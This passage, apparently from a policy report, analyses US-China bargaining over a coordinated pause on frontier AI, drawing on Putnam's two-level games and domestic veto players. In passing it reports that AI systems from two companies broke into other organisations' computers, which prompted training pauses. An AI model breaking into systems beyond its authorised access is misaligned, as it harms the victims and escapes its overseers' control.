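- If Washington were in deadlock, it would probably find a new objection once Beijing had met the old one, and would reject even generous compensation.
- If it were bluffing to get better terms, it would make counteroffers, such as a freeze that preserved its lead, and soften as a deadline approached.
- If it distrusted China, it would ask about inspectors and equipment, pay for research on verification, and start with small steps that it could reverse.

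Washington could test Beijing in the same way, by publishing its framework for American models and asking China to accept equivalent rules. If Beijing then raised a different condition, its complaint about unequal treatment would look like an excuse. These tests are imperfect because a follower might offer a pause only to gain time, the leader might refuse because it suspected this, and a government can be both distrustful and bluffing.

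Both governments have already made sacrifices over AI. Washington took two of Anthropic's models off the market for weeks, which suggests that it will interrupt an American company's business when it sees a specific danger. It has also given up chip sales to keep its lead. China has turned away most of the American chips it could buy, which may mean that it values independence from American suppliers more than speed over the next year or two. Each government could have taken these actions whether it wanted a joint pause or rejected one. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

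### Two negotiations at once

So far this report has treated Washington and Beijing as single decision-makers. The political scientist Robert Putnam argued in *Diplomacy and Domestic Politics* (1988) that a leader in international talks plays a two-level game, bargaining both with other leaders and with the people at home who can block the result, such as legislators, ministries, companies or generals. A country's win-set, in Putnam's terms, is the set of international agreements that would win enough support at home. A deal is possible only if the two countries' win-sets overlap and both leaders are willing to sign.

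Suppose the two countries are negotiating how to divide 100 units of permitted computing power. The American president would accept 40 units or more. China's leader would accept 35 or more, leaving the United States at most 65. If the leaders alone decided, they could agree on any American share from 40 to 65.

Now suppose the Senate will reject anything below 55. The possible range shrinks to between 55 and 65, and its midpoint rises from 52.5 to 60. The Senate's resistance helps the president, who can truthfully say that the Senate would reject a smaller share. The economist Thomas Schelling argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that a negotiator who is unable to concede can be in a stronger position than one who is free to.

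But the same resistance can make a deal impossible. If the Senate insisted on 70 units, no division would satisfy both the senators and China's leader. Constraints in the two countries can also block a deal together when neither would do so alone. If China's ministries and armed forces insisted on at least 50 units, the United States could get at most 50. The leaders could still settle on an American share between 40 and 50 if only China faced resistance. If the Senate also demanded at least 55, no division would work, even though both leaders would accept many possible divisions.

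Leaders therefore have a reason to exaggerate opposition at home. The other side can't easily tell whether a president is describing the Senate accurately or using it as an excuse, which adds another kind of private information to the ones Fearon described.

Putnam also distinguished voluntary defection, in which a leader chooses to break an agreement, from involuntary defection, in which a leader wants to keep it but can't get it approved. Inspections can deter cheating but can't secure a legislature's approval. In 1979 President Carter signed the SALT II treaty limiting nuclear missiles and bombers, then asked the Senate to postpone its vote after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. The Senate never voted, though both countries largely observed the limits for several years.

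### Who could block or support a deal in the United States?

Polls suggest that many American voters would tolerate a limit. Roussel and colleagues cite a finding that 64% of Americans think nobody should develop superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable. The finding comes from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against uncontrolled superintelligence, but they say a Reuters/Ipsos poll corroborated it. About 60% of Americans supported the institute's 2023 call for a six-month pause, and in a YouGov poll that year 43% were at least somewhat concerned that AI might cause human extinction. Two of the paper's seven authors list the institute among their affiliations, so they have an interest in these results.

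The questions also leave out the hardest parts of a deal. A voter who wants superintelligence to be safe may still object to Chinese inspectors in an American data centre, or to a fall in share prices. The American Enterprise Institute, a conservative-leaning think tank, argued that a moratorium would "hand an enormous advantage to China". Roussel and colleagues present this as a warning against the United States pausing alone, but an opponent could use the same words against a pause that China had joined.

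American public support for restraint would make a deal more likely by widening the range of terms Washington could get approved at home. But if Beijing thinks American voters are desperate for a pause, it can demand better terms.

A treaty needs the votes of two-thirds of the senators present, so 34 senators could block one. A president could avoid the Senate with an executive agreement, but the next president could abandon it just as easily, so Beijing would value it less. Congress could also obstruct the trade side of a deal. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, calls two pending bills on the chip supply chain, MATCH and OVERWATCH, good first steps towards tighter controls on China. If such bills became law, a president would have less freedom to offer chips in return for a limit on frontier AI.

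Some members of Congress also want more control over AI companies. Some want hearings on the Hugging Face break-in, according to the Center for American Progress, and Congress has asked the administration to publish its secret framework. But demanding an investigation of OpenAI is a much smaller step than voting to slow American development under an agreement with China.

Even the administration isn't united. Bessent had voiced differences with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick over chip restrictions, though he played them down after the Shenzhen summit. An AI deal would probably involve both the Treasury and Commerce departments, so one might promise Beijing something the other would resist.

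### The employees' letter and the companies

Some employees of AI companies have asked for a limit, even though the companies would seem its most likely opponents. In an open letter of July 2026, more than 1,300 employees asked Washington to support pacing and warned that capabilities might accelerate beyond anyone's ability to understand or control them. The letter is more credible than a similar appeal from outsiders because the signatories know the technology well and slower development could cost many of them money.

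OpenAI and Anthropic later endorsed it. According to the Center for American Progress, Anthropic said the world would benefit from a "lawful, verifiable, effective mechanism for coordinated pacing" as soon as possible. OpenAI's chief scientist wrote in favour of coordinating to slow future development as needed. Both companies had paused training on new models after their systems broke into other organisations' computers in the summer, but largely resumed it after strengthening their safeguards. Neither adopted a formal pause in response to the letter.

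Their position resembles Bessent's, because each company would slow down if the others did. It has the same ambiguity, since a company that expects no agreement can endorse pacing without expecting to slow down. But the companies have a better excuse for waiting than a government does. Competition law can forbid rivals from agreeing to hold back a product, which is presumably why Anthropic included the word "lawful". Only governments can remove that obstacle or bind companies in China.

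Supporters of pacing also don't necessarily support terms that China would accept. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei proposes requiring outside testing of frontier models and letting the American government block dangerous ones. He would be open to stricter measures if AI came to resemble weapons-grade nuclear material. Internationally, he proposes a coalition of democracies that would share chips among its members and deny them to adversaries. Other countries could join later if they met its standards. Amodei hopes that the whole world eventually will, but Beijing could easily see the coalition as the containment it already complains about.

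Companies can also block measures against China. After Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July, the administration reportedly considered acting against Chinese open-weight models. American technology companies strongly opposed the idea, and the administration hadn't acted by September. A proposal to restrict open release would probably meet the same opposition at home and resistance from Beijing.

### Who could block or support a deal in China?

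Putnam's theory also applies outside democracies, since a ministry or an army can refuse to carry out an agreement just as a legislature can refuse to approve it. Putnam thought a dictatorship would find it harder to claim that opposition at home limited what it could agree to. Xi can probably overrule more opponents than Trump can, so China's win-set may be close to whatever Xi himself would accept. This would make a Chinese promise easier to obtain but weaken Beijing's excuse for refusing one.

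It is unclear what Xi would accept. He has repeated all year that AI must stay under human control, but this commits him to little. Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab notes that people in China define "loss of control" in many different ways. The Center for American Progress argues that the party has a selfish reason to care, because a rogue system that caused nationwide chaos could threaten its rule. That inference about Chinese interests is plausible, but it doesn't show what Chinese leaders have decided.

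Outsiders know even less about the ministries. The foreign ministry announces the dialogues, while customs officials have blocked American chips and the armed forces are buying AI. None of this shows which of them could stop Xi from signing a limit, or would try. Chinese companies have an obvious interest in staying free to release open models and in getting more chips, but foreigners know their views mostly from selected quotations.

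Chinese experts who publish on the subject generally favour cooperation. Scholars at Fudan University (2026) call the long-term prospects for working with the United States on AI promising, and Tsinghua CISS has worked with Brookings on these questions since 2019. People's Daily Online's *AI for good* (2026) also interviews experts who support cooperation, but accuses American institutions and companies of smearing Chinese AI. These are universities and party media writing soon after the leaders had approved a dialogue, so their support for it is unsurprising. They endorse cooperation but do not endorse halting China's best training runs. A strong published objection to Xi's policy from a Chinese expert would be better evidence of disagreement, but experts who object have good reason to stay silent.

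Putnam's study of the 1978 economic summit in Bonn shows why this gap matters. The governments there agreed to policies they wouldn't have adopted without the talks, but only because a powerful minority inside each government already wanted what foreigners were demanding, and the talks gave that minority the extra influence it needed. In the United States, the employees who signed the letter and the officials who have restricted dangerous models could form such a group, though it isn't yet clear that they are powerful enough. In China, there may be an equivalent group around the scientists who test models for extreme risks, but outsiders can't tell whether anyone with power listens to them.
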